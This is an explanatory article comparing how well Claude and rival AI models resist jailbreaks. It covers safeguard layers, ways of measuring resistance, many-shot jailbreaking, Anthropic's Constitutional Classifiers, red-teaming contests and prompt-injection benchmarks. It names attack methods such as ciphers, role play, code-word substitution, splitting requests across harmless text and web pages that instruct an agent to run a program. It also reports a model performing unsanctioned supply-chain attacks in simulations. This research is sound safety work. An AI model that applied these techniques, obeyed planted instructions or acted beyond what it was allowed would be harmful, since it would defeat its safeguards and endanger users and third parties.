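# How well Claude resists jailbreaks compared with rival AI models

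## What a jailbreak is and how resistance is measured

Claude is a family of AI models from Anthropic. Its main rivals are OpenAI's GPT models, Google's Gemini and xAI's Grok. All of them can explain chemistry, write software and work through long tasks on a computer, and some of that ability could help someone build a weapon or break into a network. The developers therefore add safeguards meant to stop their models from giving certain kinds of help. A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model that gets past those safeguards. Known kinds include role play, requests hidden in a code or a foreign language, and conversations that approach the forbidden subject in small steps.

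Researchers comparing how well Claude and its rivals resist jailbreaks have used different definitions of success and different units.

### Layers of safeguards

Refusal training changes the model itself by rewarding it for declining harmful requests. A classifier is a separate, usually smaller model that checks the user's prompt, or the main model's answer as it is generated, and blocks what it classifies as harmful. Monitoring is slower. The company reviews past use for signs of misuse and can ban the accounts responsible. For Claude Fable 5, a 2026 model, Anthropic lists classifiers alongside safety training, offline monitoring and access controls.

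A user who gets a refusal usually cannot tell which layer stopped the request, and the layers can differ greatly in strength. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) took a sample of prompts that volunteers had written to break Claude and ran them against versions with more or fewer layers. About 14% succeeded against refusal training alone, 2% when a classifier also screened the prompts, and 0.5% when a second classifier screened the answers as well.

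A test result therefore describes a whole system on a given date, not just the model. A result for one category of misuse also may not hold for another. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* says some components guard against a single category and leave the others much more exposed. The institute, a government body that tests developers' safeguards, also found almost no relation between how capable a model was and how well it resisted attack (R² = 0.097, where 1 would be a perfect fit). Resistance seemed to depend on how much work the company had put into its defences.

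Making a model more resistant to jailbreaks tends to increase over-refusal, the blocking of harmless requests. A model that refused everything would pass any jailbreak test but be useless. Anthropic gave Fable 5's classifiers what it calls a safety margin, setting them to block a wide range of probably harmless cybersecurity requests so that fewer dangerous ones would get through.

### Who attacks, and how far the attack reaches

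In a jailbreak, the user is the attacker. Simon Willison (2024), a programmer who writes about AI security, complained that people kept confusing jailbreaks with prompt injection. He uses "prompt injection" for attacks on applications built on top of a model, in which untrusted text gets mixed with the developer's trusted instructions and the model follows the wrong ones. Other writers use the term more loosely, for any instructions that make an AI agent (a model that acts on a user's behalf) break its rules. Indirect injection hides such instructions in material the agent reads, such as an email, so the user is the victim. In a 2024 case that Willison describes, the security researcher Johann Rehberger attacked a demonstration version of Claude that could operate a computer, using a web page that told it to download a program and start it. Refusing a user's harmful request and ignoring instructions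 planted in a web page are different skills, so a good score on one is weak evidence about the other.

Jailbreaks also differ in how broadly and reliably they work. A model that produces something offensive once has failed, but that failure gives an attacker little to build on. In *State of Jailbreaks* (2025), Xander Davies of the UK institute likens a universal jailbreak to a recipe that repeatedly yields harmful and accurate information. Sharma and colleagues define it as a prompting method that reliably gets past the safeguards on the vast majority of queries in a domain and draws out detailed, specific answers. They single it out because a beginner trying to make a weapon needs help with many steps and cannot check whether the answers are right.

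Testers define a universal jailbreak differently. In Anthropic's first large trial, it had to get answers to all ten test questions with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), a technical report from the nonprofit research group FAR.AI, requires success on more than 75% of the requests in at least one domain. The UK institute looks for accuracy close to that of a similar model with no safeguards. "No universal jailbreak found" can therefore describe quite different results. Anthropic's draft severity scale for cybersecurity jailbreaks scores how broadly a jailbreak works by degree, together with how much the attacker gains, how easily the technique turns into a working attack and how easy it is to discover.

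### Success rates, dollars and hours

The attack success rate, the most common measure, is the share of attack attempts that succeed. It is easy to misread because it depends on the attacker, the requests, the number of tries and the grader. Timm and colleagues counted a reply as a success only if automated graders found that it was compliant, stayed on topic and contained at least half of a list of harmful details. They checked the graders against 600 replies that people had labelled. The graders counted 2.3% of the failed attacks as successes and missed 23.6% of the real jailbreaks. Errors of that size make the measured rate too low when the true rate is above roughly 9%, and too high when it is below.

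The same group also measures resistance in dollars. It combined 67 known techniques at random into 1,000 attacks, ran them against each model, and estimated what an attacker would have to spend to find one universal jailbreak. Where it found none, it gives a statistical lower bound on that cost. The estimates differed more than a hundredfold between models. In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI cautions that the dollar figures show how hard an attack is to find with its own tools and are not market prices. They also cover only static attacks, which the tester fixes in advance. Adaptive attacks, which the attacker revises in response to the model's replies, cost more to run but can work where static ones fail. *Risk Under Pressure*, a paper from June 2026, proposes measuring resistance in computing effort instead.

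The UK institute measures how many hours an expert needs to find a universal jailbreak. For two leading systems released six months apart, the time for biological misuse rose from 10 minutes to more than 7 hours. The 10-minute jailbreak used a flaw that was already public, while the longer one required a new technique. Davies also reports that jailbreaks took 5 hours for biological misuse and 10 minutes for other harmful content. This time reflects what a determined attacker faces better than a success rate does, because the experts adapt as they go. It also depends on the skill of one small team, and the institute expects that a novice would need far longer. The institute has found a universal jailbreak in every system it has tested, so its measure compares systems by how long each takes to jailbreak.

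### What repeated attempts do to a low success rate

Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability p, and each is independent of the others. The chance that k attempts all fail is (1 − p)^k, so the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − p)^k

If each attempt succeeds with probability p = 4.4% and an attacker makes k = 50 independent attempts, the chance that they all fail is 0.956^50, or about 0.105. The attacker then has about an 89% chance of succeeding at least once, so a low success rate per attempt offers little protection against someone who can try fifty times.

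Real attempts are not independent. A prompt that failed once will often fail again for the same reason, so the formula overestimates the chance of a successful jailbreak. It underestimates that chance when the attacker learns from each reply. If the developer bans the account after ten tries, k is limited to ten for that account.

Requests also differ in how likely they are to get a harmful answer. Imagine that 44 requests out of 1,000 always get one and the other 956 never do. The average success rate is again 4.4% after one try, but it is still 4.4% after fifty tries per request. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) reports a milder version of this in data from repeated attacks on Claude, GPT-4, Gemini and Meta's Llama 3 8B, with 159 harmful requests. Each individual request followed the formula, but for most of the models the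 average over all requests rose much more slowly because some requests had a tiny chance of success. Llama 3 8B was the exception. Every request got a harmful answer from it within the permitted number of tries, and its average rose faster.

Researchers disagree about how the success rate of jailbreaks grows at large numbers of attempts. Halder, Banerjee and Pehlevan (2026), in *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models*, report that adversarial text in the prompt can turn slow growth into exponential growth. *Escaping Alignment* (2026) disputes that there is a clean law and attributes the apparent switch to the limited size of the datasets. Until this is settled, a success rate measured over a hundred attempts is a poor guide to the rate after many thousands.

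### Many-shot jailbreaking

Anthropic's own *Many-shot Jailbreaking* (Anil, Durmus and colleagues, April 2024) was an early study that tested the same attack on several developers' models. The attack exploits the growth of the context window, the amount of text a model can take in at once. At the start of 2023 a typical window held about as much as a long essay; a year later some held several novels. The attacker fills that space with invented examples of an assistant complying with harmful requests and puts the real request at the end. Models pick up patterns from the text in front of them, which researchers call in-context learning, and with enough examples the pattern outweighs the refusal training. On Claude 2.0, the attack had no effect with five examples but worked consistently with 256.

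The team tested Claude 2.0, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, Meta's Llama 2 70B and Mistral AI's Mistral 7B. About 128 examples were enough to bring out the unwanted behaviour in all five. The team left out Google's models because they did not provide the probability readings that the method needed. The comparison is weak evidence for ranking developers because it uses only yes-or-no questions about malign personality traits, and the team ran most of its other experiments, including those on weapons and disinformation, on Claude 2.0 alone. In the NeurIPS conference version of the paper, Anil and colleagues describe Claude 2.0 as one of the most robust models on HarmBench, a public set of jailbreak tests. The many-shot attack still worked better against Claude 2.0 than the other techniques in that set, sometimes by a wide margin.

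The main finding was a regularity. With n examples in the prompt, the probability P of a harmful answer follows a power law:

−log P = C · n^(−α) + K

The left side is an average over many requests, and it shrinks towards zero as a harmful answer becomes certain. C sets the starting level, α sets how fast additional examples help the attacker, and K is a floor that no number of examples can get below. If, for illustration, α = 0.5 and K = 0, each fourfold increase in the number of examples halves −log P, so a probability of 1% becomes 10%, then about 32% after another fourfold increase. The team found the same kind of curve on harmless tasks such as trivia questions, so a fix that stops the model from learning harmful patterns in a prompt may also damage its ability to learn useful ones. Within the Claude 2.0 family, larger models had a larger α and needed fewer examples.

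Fine-tuning, which is further training on chosen material, raised C and left α almost unchanged, both in ordinary safety training and in training on many-shot attacks themselves. In the illustration above, doubling C means that the attacker needs four times as many examples. That is an obstacle in a short context window, but a long one can still hold enough examples for the attack to succeed. Combining the attack with another jailbreak also lowers C again. Anthropic's *Many-shot jailbreaking* (2024), the post that accompanied the paper, acknowledges that fine-tuning "merely delayed the jailbreak".

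Changing the prompt before it reached the model worked better. With 205 examples and requests that involved deception, 61% of attacks succeeded without a defence. Adding examples of refusals before the prompt reduced this only to 54%, while adding a written warning before and after it reduced it to 2%. The team had not yet measured how the warning affected the model's usefulness on ordinary long prompts, and it did not report any attempts by attackers to word their prompts to get around the warning.

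Anthropic briefed rival developers before it published the attack. According to its post, the company wanted to encourage a culture of sharing such exploits openly among developers and researchers, and hoped that wider knowledge would speed up a fix. It thought secrecy would be of little use because the attack was so simple that others would probably find it soon. It also thought it was better to publish then than later, because the models of 2024 could not yet do catastrophic harm.

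Later results on newer models are mixed. *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking* (2025) reproduced the power law on Llama 3.1 8B. *What Really Matters in Many-Shot Attacks?* (2025) found that attack success did not rise steadily with the number of examples in Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models, so the number of examples alone evidently does not decide the outcome. In one series, the 7B model's rate went from 10% with no examples to 0% with four and 92% with 128. The 14B model peaked at 75% with four examples and dropped to 2% with 128, and the 72B model never passed 10%. On these figures, larger models were safer, the reverse of the trend within the Claude 2.0 family.

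*Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration* (2026) still treats many-shot jailbreaking as an open problem and proposes adding one fixed example of safe behaviour at the end of the prompt. For Claude, the trial of Anthropic's classifiers provides more telling evidence, because Sharma and colleagues found no many-shot attacks among the successful ones. They had expected a classifier on the answers to help, since it judges what the model writes, regardless of the prompt's length. The absence does not prove that the classifiers stop many-shot attacks, because attackers look for the weakest point and found easier ones in that trial.

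## Anthropic's classifiers and the attempts to break them

Anthropic calls this defence Constitutional Classifiers because it trains the classifiers from a constitution, a set of written rules about what Claude may and may not provide. The first version appeared in early 2025, and a successor that uses much less computing power followed in January 2026. Attackers found universal jailbreaks of the first version and of an intermediate design, but they have not yet found one for the successor in Anthropic's own tests.

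### From written rules to a working filter

The constitution lists forbidden and allowed categories in ordinary English. In the version for chemical weapons, the forbidden list includes buying and purifying restricted chemicals, and the allowed list includes explaining high-school chemistry. The allowed list reduces over-refusal by giving the classifiers examples of harmless questions that resemble dangerous ones.

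Sharma and colleagues then use a model without refusal training to write prompts in every category, along with harmful and harmless answers to them. A second model removes any refusals. The team expands this data by translating it, paraphrasing it, rewriting it in the style of known jailbreaks, and combining these changes. They also have a model invent new attacks from descriptions of old ones. Finally, they add harmless material from contractors to the training set. When a new danger appears, the team can edit the rules and generate new data.

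From this data the team trains two classifiers. The input classifier reads the prompt. The output classifier reads Claude's answer as it appears, one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and after each token it estimates the probability that the complete answer will be harmful. If the estimate crosses a threshold, the system cuts the answer off. Training minimises

L = λ · L_NTP + Σ L_BCE(y, p_T′)

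where the sum runs over every position T′ in the answer. The label y is 1 if the whole answer is harmful and 0 if not, and p_T′ is the classifier's estimate after T′ tokens. L_BCE is a penalty that grows as the estimate moves away from the label. L_NTP is the usual penalty for predicting the next token badly, and λ sets its weight. The system cannot take back a decision to stop, so during training the team gradually replaces the estimate at each token with the highest estimate so far.

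Each classifier covers a weakness of the other. The output classifier can catch harmful text whatever trick produced it, unless the text is encoded, so the team trains the input classifier to block prompts that try to set up a code.

### Three tests of three versions

The first test used a prototype that guarded the June 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Anthropic recruited attackers through HackerOne, a company that runs programmes paying people to find security flaws. Over two months, 183 active participants spent more than 3,000 hours trying to get answers to ten forbidden questions about CBRN weapons. Anthropic offered up to $15,000 per report and paid out $95,000 in all. None of the 113 reports contained answers to all ten questions with even half the detail of an unguarded model's answers. Nine contained answers to more than six questions at that level. One report looked like a universal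 jailbreak until the team traced it to a software error that had let up to 128 more tokens through after the output classifier flagged the response.

Many of the best reports had exploited the grading. Some participants reworded a question until it was almost harmless, and others elicited very long answers that gained points through length. The result still has limited practical value because the prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, too much for a commercial product.

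For the second test, the team built a more lenient system, with smaller classifiers and a constitution for chemical weapons, to guard the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The team generated 10,000 jailbreak prompts, and Sharma and colleagues report that the classifiers cut their success rate from 86% to 4.4%. Refusals of ordinary traffic rose by 0.38 percentage points, which was not a statistically significant increase in a sample of 5,000 conversations, though the rise was more noticeable for questions about chemistry. The classifiers increased the computing power required by 23.7%.

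Without the classifiers, Claude stopped only 14% of these attacks. Refusal training alone did much better in the previous section's comparison of layers, where only 14% of attacks succeeded. The choice of prompts explains much of the gap. The earlier comparison used prompts from the prototype's attackers, who had often changed a question so much that even a model without safety training gave a harmful answer only 16% of the time. For the automated test, the team threw out every prompt that failed against such a model. Neither figure is a general success rate for jailbreaks of Claude, but the automated test shows that refusal training did little against attacks already known to work on a model without safety training. The 4.4% also comes from static attacks that Anthropic itself had prepared.

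The third test was open to the public from February 3 to 10, 2025. It had eight questions about chemical weapons, and 339 participants spent roughly 3,700 hours on them. Nobody passed all eight in the first five days, but four entrants did in the last two. Anthropic judged that one of them, the team of Altynbek Ismailov and Salia Asanova, had a universal jailbreak. A second entry was borderline because its author had to feed parts of the answer into the last question. The other two got detailed answers to every question, but their methods did not meet the contest's definition of universal. Anthropic paid the four a total of $55,000. The most effective methods included ciphers, role play and replacing dangerous words with harmless ones.

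The challenge was easier than real misuse in some ways. Participants learned immediately from an automated grader whether an answer was detailed enough, while a real attacker would have to follow the instructions to find out. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, although in normal operation it could investigate users who repeatedly triggered them and fix the weakness those users had found. The challenge was harder in other ways, because a real attacker has no deadline, may need only some of the answers, and can use a different jailbreak for each.

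### Whether a partial jailbreak matters

Willison objected to the universal standard on the day the challenge opened, arguing that a jailbreak that worked on only some of the questions would still reveal worrying gaps. The prototype test had already produced nine reports of roughly that kind, and Anthropic did not count them as a failure of the system.

Anthropic reasons that the attacker is a beginner who needs reliable help with a long series of steps. Sharma and colleagues illustrate this with a simple model based on their most successful participant, who got fully detailed answers to six of the ten questions. They assume that an attacker has a 60% chance of getting such an answer at each step, so the chance of getting all ten answers in a ten-step process is 0.6^10, or about 0.6%. They conclude that the classifiers could reduce the help available to a beginner by several orders of magnitude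 when a process has many steps.

That conclusion depends on the steps being independent and equally hard, as the team acknowledges. In its own data, more than 30 reports answered the easiest question at the half-detail level, but only four answered the hardest. The argument is also weaker for more skilled attackers. A trained chemist who lacks only two steps would get both answers 36% of the time under the same assumption. Willison's objection is therefore strongest for experts, while the universal standard makes most sense for beginners. Anthropic's 2026 severity scale for cybersecurity jailbreaks also scores partial ones, which is partly in line with his position.

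### The 2026 successor

Further paid red-teaming was more successful against the 2025 design than the public challenge had been. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) reports four universal jailbreaks of that design, which took an average of 27 hours to find. Attackers mainly either scattered the pieces of a harmful request through harmless material to get it past the input classifier, or had Claude disguise its answer to get it past the output classifier.

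These tricks also make Claude less useful to the attacker. Claude Opus 4 normally scored 74.2% on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science questions, but scored 32.3% and 49% under two such attacks. The gap between the two attacked scores worried the team because it suggests that a better attack could preserve even more of the model's ability.

The first change was an *exchange classifier*, which reads the answer alongside the prompt that led to it. A harmless-looking answer about food flavourings no longer passes if the prompt has made "flavouring" a code word for a chemical. But this classifier was larger than the old output classifier, and it raised the cost of the safeguards by about 50%.

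Two-stage screening reduced the amount of computation needed. A small classifier checks every exchange and passes the suspicious ones, about 10% of traffic, to a larger classifier. A false alarm at the first stage uses some computing time but does not lead to a refusal, so the team could make that stage very sensitive.

In the final version, a *probe* replaces the small classifier. While Claude produces an answer, it computes long lists of internal numbers, called activations, for every token. The probe reuses them:

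p = σ(W · ψ + b)

Here ψ is the list of activations at a given token, W and b are weights learned in training, and σ converts the result into a probability. The probe adds almost no computation because the main model already produces the activations. In the team's worked example, a probe needs about 377,000 operations per token, while a small separate classifier needs about 8 billion. The team smooths the probe's scores across neighbouring tokens so that one odd word does not block an answer. If the score is still high, the larger classifier also scores the exchange, and the final decision uses a weighted average of the two scores (55% probe, 45% classifier).

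Anthropic argues that Claude's activations are harder for an attacker to manipulate than the text it writes. The team's data offer some indirect support. On about 7,000 stored attempts, the probe and the larger classifier tended to make different mistakes, and together they stopped more attacks than either alone.

The table gives the red-teaming results for each stage of the design. A high-risk jailbreak got the model to answer more than five of eight CBRN questions with at least half the detail of an unguarded model's answers, and a universal jailbreak got it to answer all eight.

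| Design | Attempts | High-risk jailbreaks | Universal jailbreaks | Computing cost (2025 design = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers (2025) | 695,000 | 13 | 4 | 100 |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 1 | 150 |
| Two-stage screening | 569,000 | 5 | 0 | 27.8 |
| Two-stage screening with probe (final) | 198,000 | 1 | 0 | 3.5 |

The final system clearly saves computing. Anthropic estimates that it uses roughly 1% of the computing needed to run Claude Opus 4. The gain in resistance is less certain because testers found so few high-risk jailbreaks. If the final system were as easy to break as the 2025 design, 198,000 attempts would produce 3.7 high-risk jailbreaks on average, but attackers would find one or none about 12% of the time. That calculation treats the attempts as independent, which they are not. The final system also faced about 1,700 hours of red-teaming,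 less than half the effort that went into the public challenge.

Attackers in the paid programme found no universal jailbreaks of the two-stage screening version, but experts outside the programme did. They needed automated tools and a great deal of effort.

Anthropic also announced an 87% drop in refusals of harmless requests, from 0.38% to 0.05%, but the two figures were measured under different settings. The 0.38% comes from the 2025 paper, and the 0.05% comes from a month in which the system ran in the background on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5. In the newer paper's side-by-side comparison, the 2025 design refused 0.073% of traffic, which makes the drop closer to a third.

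### What the UK institute found

The UK AI Security Institute has tested both Anthropic's and OpenAI's safeguards. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* acknowledges that government testers found universal jailbreaks of the company's system, some designed around its particular defences. Anthropic used these jailbreaks to improve its filters, but it does not say how long the testers needed to find them.

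In the UK AI Security Institute's best-known comparison, the newer of two leading systems took roughly 40 times as much expert effort to jailbreak for biological misuse as the older one. The two jailbreaks were similarly effective, working on 98% and 89% of requests. The institute does not name either system, so the improvement can't be attributed to Anthropic or OpenAI. It does list Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, along with a training method from OpenAI, among the added layers of defence behind such progress. In another comparison, also for biological misuse, one unnamed company's model took 30 minutes to jailbreak and another's took about ten times as long.

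*Boundary Point Jailbreaking* (AI Security Institute, February 2026) describes an automated attack that raised the average score for harmful detail on biological questions from 0% to 25.5% against Anthropic's classifiers, or to 68% with some extra prompting. The attack reached 75.6% against OpenAI's input classifier for GPT-5.

The results that both identify the model and say how long the jailbreak took are all for OpenAI models, and they cover hacking rather than biology. The institute's experts needed six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5. According to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*, the jailbreak drew out forbidden content for every malicious request OpenAI had supplied, including in long tasks where the model worked as an agent.

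GPT-5.6 had stronger safeguards, including classifiers that read the model's activations, much as Anthropic's probe does, but the institute still broke them. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) confirms that the testers found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round before launch, often within hours, and that the model appeared to keep its full hacking ability under them. OpenAI's own automated search was far less successful. It used more than 700,000 GPU hours, and with the best jailbreak it found, the model completed only 10% of a set of hacking tasks, then none after OpenAI made repairs.

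The institute had advantages a criminal would lack. OpenAI let the institute's testers see the exact wording of the rules, the reasoning of the model that monitored the conversation, and the classifiers' verdicts in real time. An outsider would therefore need at least as many hours as the institute did. OpenAI worked to fix the jailbreaks the institute found before release, but the institute expected more testing to find similar ones.

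The institute does not appear to have published a comparable time for any Claude model. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) states that nobody had found a universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 by June 30, 2026, but this is the company's own account and does not measure the effort spent looking for one. The institute may not publish a time for Claude soon. *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* (Jones, 2026) reports that September was the first time Anthropic released a model without giving it to the institute. Later that month, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) described reports that the institute would not get to test new models from either company.

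The institute has published results for OpenAI's GPT-6 models, but they don't measure resistance to jailbreaks. For the AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026), testers switched off the model's cyber classifiers to see what it would attempt without them. In December, Kovacs (2026) reported in *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round* that GPT-6 and GPT-6.2 Astra had beaten the institute's most difficult hacking exercise, which measures skill rather than safeguards. OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of the requests in its cyber jailbreak tests and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%. OpenAI designed those tests and ran them on its own models, so they can't show how either model compares with Claude.

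## Tests that compare Claude with rival models

In tests that use the same attacks on several developers' models, Claude usually comes first or ties for first with OpenAI's best model. But most of the large tests measure whether attackers can trick AI agents into breaking their rules, not whether a model will help someone build a weapon.

### Gray Swan's competitions

Gray Swan, an AI security company, held a month-long public contest in March and April 2025. Participants tried to make agents built on 22 models break specific rules, for example by revealing a secret or using a tool for a forbidden purpose. Gray Swan (2025) counted 1.8 million attempts and about 62,000 successes. Some attacks came directly from the user and others were placed in data the agent read, so the results combine jailbreaks with indirect prompt injection.

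Claude 3.7 Sonnet had the lowest attack success rate, 1.47%, when it was set to reason before answering. Without that setting its rate was 1.61%, and the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet followed at 1.85%. The best model from another company was OpenAI's GPT-4o at 2.41%, close to Anthropic's small Claude 3.5 Haiku at 2.44%. Meta's Llama 3.3 70B came last at 6.49%. Participants broke every model many times on all 44 target behaviours. Seven models remain anonymous at their developers' request, and none of the named ones is from Google, so readers can't use the ranking to compare Claude with Gemini.

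Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, whose models were tested, were among the event's co-sponsors. The UK AI Security Institute was the main sponsor and ruled on disputed results. Participants did not know which model they were attacking, so favouritism is unlikely. But the co-sponsors received all the attacks, which may help them prepare later models for similar tests.

A second contest dealt only with indirect injection. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports about 272,000 attempts by 464 participants against 13 models. For example, an attacker might plant text in a marketing email so that an assistant asked to find urgent messages would mark a contract deadline as read. In nearly all scenarios, an attack counted as successful only if the agent also hid it from the user in its final reply, so the success rates leave out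 cases in which an agent did the harmful thing but revealed the attack.

Attacks succeeded least often against Claude Opus 4.5, at 0.5%, and most often against Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, at 8.5%. The two other Claude models had rates of 1.0% and 1.3%. Attackers succeeded at least once against Opus 4.5 in 13 of 37 scenarios and against Gemini in all 37. Gemini was most vulnerable when operating a computer through its screen, where 16.2% of attacks worked. Across all the models, Dziemian and colleagues found only a weak, statistically insignificant link between general ability and resistance to attacks, much as the UK institute did for safeguards against misuse.

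Anthropic proposed this contest, and its employees co-wrote the paper with employees of OpenAI and Meta and staff of the UK and US government institutes. Gray Swan asked developers to switch off separate filters, so the results describe the models alone. A few skilled participants produced a large share of the successful attacks, but most models faced a similar number of attackers, and the ranking stayed largely stable throughout.

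### Attacks that carry over to other models

After the contest, the team reran 2,679 successful attacks on all the models. Those that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5 worked between 44% and 81% of the time on each of the other models. None of the attacks that had beaten Alibaba's Qwen3 VL worked on Opus 4.5, and 1% worked on Claude Sonnet 4.5. The US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) helped with the analysis. Its *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* also concludes that attacks tend to transfer from more robust models to less robust ones, but not the other way round.

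The sample included only 44 attacks on Opus 4.5, so the exact percentages are uncertain, but the difference between the two directions is very large. Anyone who collects attacks that work on weaker models and reruns them on Claude will overestimate its resistance, because the collection will lack most of the attacks that work on Claude. Across all the reruns, 2.5% of attacks worked on Opus 4.5, 45% on Gemini 2.5 Pro, and 16% on the newer Gemini 3 Pro. Many of those attacks came from models that were easy to break.

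### What happens over fifteen attempts

Gray Swan has since built a benchmark of indirect injections with the UK institute, CAISI and several AI developers. Its 1,130 attacks, spread across 28 scenarios, were chosen because they worked on many models. In July 2026, Anthropic published results from the benchmark in the system card (safety report) for Claude Opus 5. The last column below shows what the formula for repeated attempts predicts if every attempt is independent.

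| Model | Success in 1 attempt | Success within 15 attempts | Predicted for 15 if independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 2.0% | 3.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 5.5% | 7.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1% | 20.0% | 37.6% |

For Sol, the most capable version of GPT-5.6, the prediction is nearly twice the measured figure. This is probably because attacks work more often in some scenarios than in others, like the unevenness described earlier for harmful requests. As a hypothetical example, if attacks worked 14.5% of the time in six of the 28 scenarios and never in the other 22, one attempt would succeed 3.1% of the time on average, and at least one of fifteen attempts would succeed only about 19% of the time. An agent with a low average can therefore still be easy to hijack in a few tasks.

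The best model from another developer, Meta's Muse Spark, had a rate of 16.5% within fifteen attempts, and the two other versions of GPT-5.6 had rates of 30.4% and 43.9%. Anthropic tested Claude without its additional safeguards but tested the rivals through their public services, which may have had safeguards of their own. If anything, this difference would make Claude look worse. But Anthropic also helped to choose this kind of test and published the results itself. It warns that the figure for Gemini 3.1 Pro is not comparable, because participants had developed some of the attacks against that model. In September, Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5.1 was its most robust model so far on the benchmark.

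These attacks are static, and a harder set succeeds much more often. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* describes an earlier Gray Swan benchmark of very strong attacks. Their success rate against Opus 4.5 was 4.7% with one attempt, 33.6% within ten and 63% within a hundred. Rates for rivals such as Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1 reached 92%. Opus 4.5 had a 0.5% rate in the second contest, where failed experiments also counted as attempts. The ranking was similar in both tests.

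Anthropic's adaptive tests also show that a model can score well on a static benchmark and still be vulnerable to adaptive attacks. Claude Mythos 5, which is the same underlying model as Fable 5 but with fewer restrictions on biology and cybersecurity, had an attack success rate of only 2.6% within fifteen attempts on the benchmark. But when professional red-teamers attacked it as a web-browsing agent, with ten attempts per scenario and no extra safeguards, they succeeded in 71 of 129 scenarios. Against Opus 5 with reasoning switched on, they succeeded in 11 of 129. With Anthropic's strongest safeguards, which screen both what the agent reads and what it is about to do, no attack on either model succeeded.

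That last result prompted The Decoder's headline, *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. The result applies to a fixed set of scenarios in Anthropic's own product, and the test did not include rival models. The security writer Bruce Schneier is more cautious in *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (Schneier on Security, 2026). He thinks prompt injection is impossible to prevent in general, but that developers are getting much better at blocking specific cases.

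### FAR.AI's test of weapons and hacking requests

FAR.AI's leaderboard is more relevant to misuse. Its testers asked for help with hacking and with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons. They used the 67 static techniques mentioned earlier, which include personas, fictional documents, encodings and scripted follow-up messages. They tried 1,000 random combinations of these techniques and 500 that an experienced red-teamer had put together.

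Timm and colleagues wrote 360 harmful requests, 72 for each of the five domains. Half are for technical details with little legitimate use, and the other half openly state a harmful aim. The team tested combinations in three rounds because running every combination on every request would have cost too much. A combination first had to succeed on at least half of eight requests in a domain, then on at least half of 24 others. Combinations that passed both rounds were tested on all 72 requests and counted as universal if they succeeded on at least three quarters.

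| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random combinations | Among 500 expert combinations | Average cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | over $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | over $14,000 |

More than three quarters of the expert's combinations worked against Grok, compared with about 6% of the random ones. The expert had not tailored these combinations to any particular model, so an attacker who did could probably do better. Grok's and Gemini's weaknesses varied by subject, however, and the random search found no universal jailbreak for biology in either model.

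The costs of $58 and $278 are the money spent divided by the number of jailbreaks found. A real attacker needs only one jailbreak but has to check that it is reliable, and many of those found were close variants of each other. When Timm and colleagues allowed for this, the estimates, which exclude biology, rose to between $102 and $206 for Grok and between $307 and $581 for Gemini, depending on the domain. The order of the models stayed the same under every set of assumptions they tried.

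The $14,000 bound for Claude and GPT is based on a test that found no universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random combinations of techniques. If a share r of all combinations were universal jailbreaks, the chance of finding none in 1,000 random draws would be (1 − r)^1000. That chance falls to 5% when r is about 0.3%, so the team can be 95% confident that the true share is no higher. This shows that universal jailbreaks are rare among the combinations for these two models, but there are more than 100 million valid combinations, so 300,000 of them could still be universal jailbreaks. The real number may also be zero.

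The July results also give no reason to prefer Claude to GPT. FAR.AI did not find a universal jailbreak for the two companies' previous models, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, either. It attributes the strongest results to more than a year of work on layered defences, and argues in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* that other developers could close the gap with methods already in use. FAR.AI plans to add new models as they appear, but the July results predate Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released in November (Anthropic, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026).

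### What static attacks miss

The results for GPT-5.6 show the limits of FAR.AI's method. In July, FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for hacking in the model, although the UK institute's experts had found them in every round of their tests. The experts had inside information that FAR.AI lacked, but they could also adapt their attacks. An adaptive attacker can learn from a partial answer which part of the request triggered the refusal, change that part and try again. Developers can also train their safeguards on known techniques and combinations of them, which makes a static test easier to pass without making a new attack much harder to find.

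FAR.AI left out adaptive methods because of their cost. The methods it named as excluded include Boundary Point Jailbreaking, which the UK institute used against Anthropic's classifiers.

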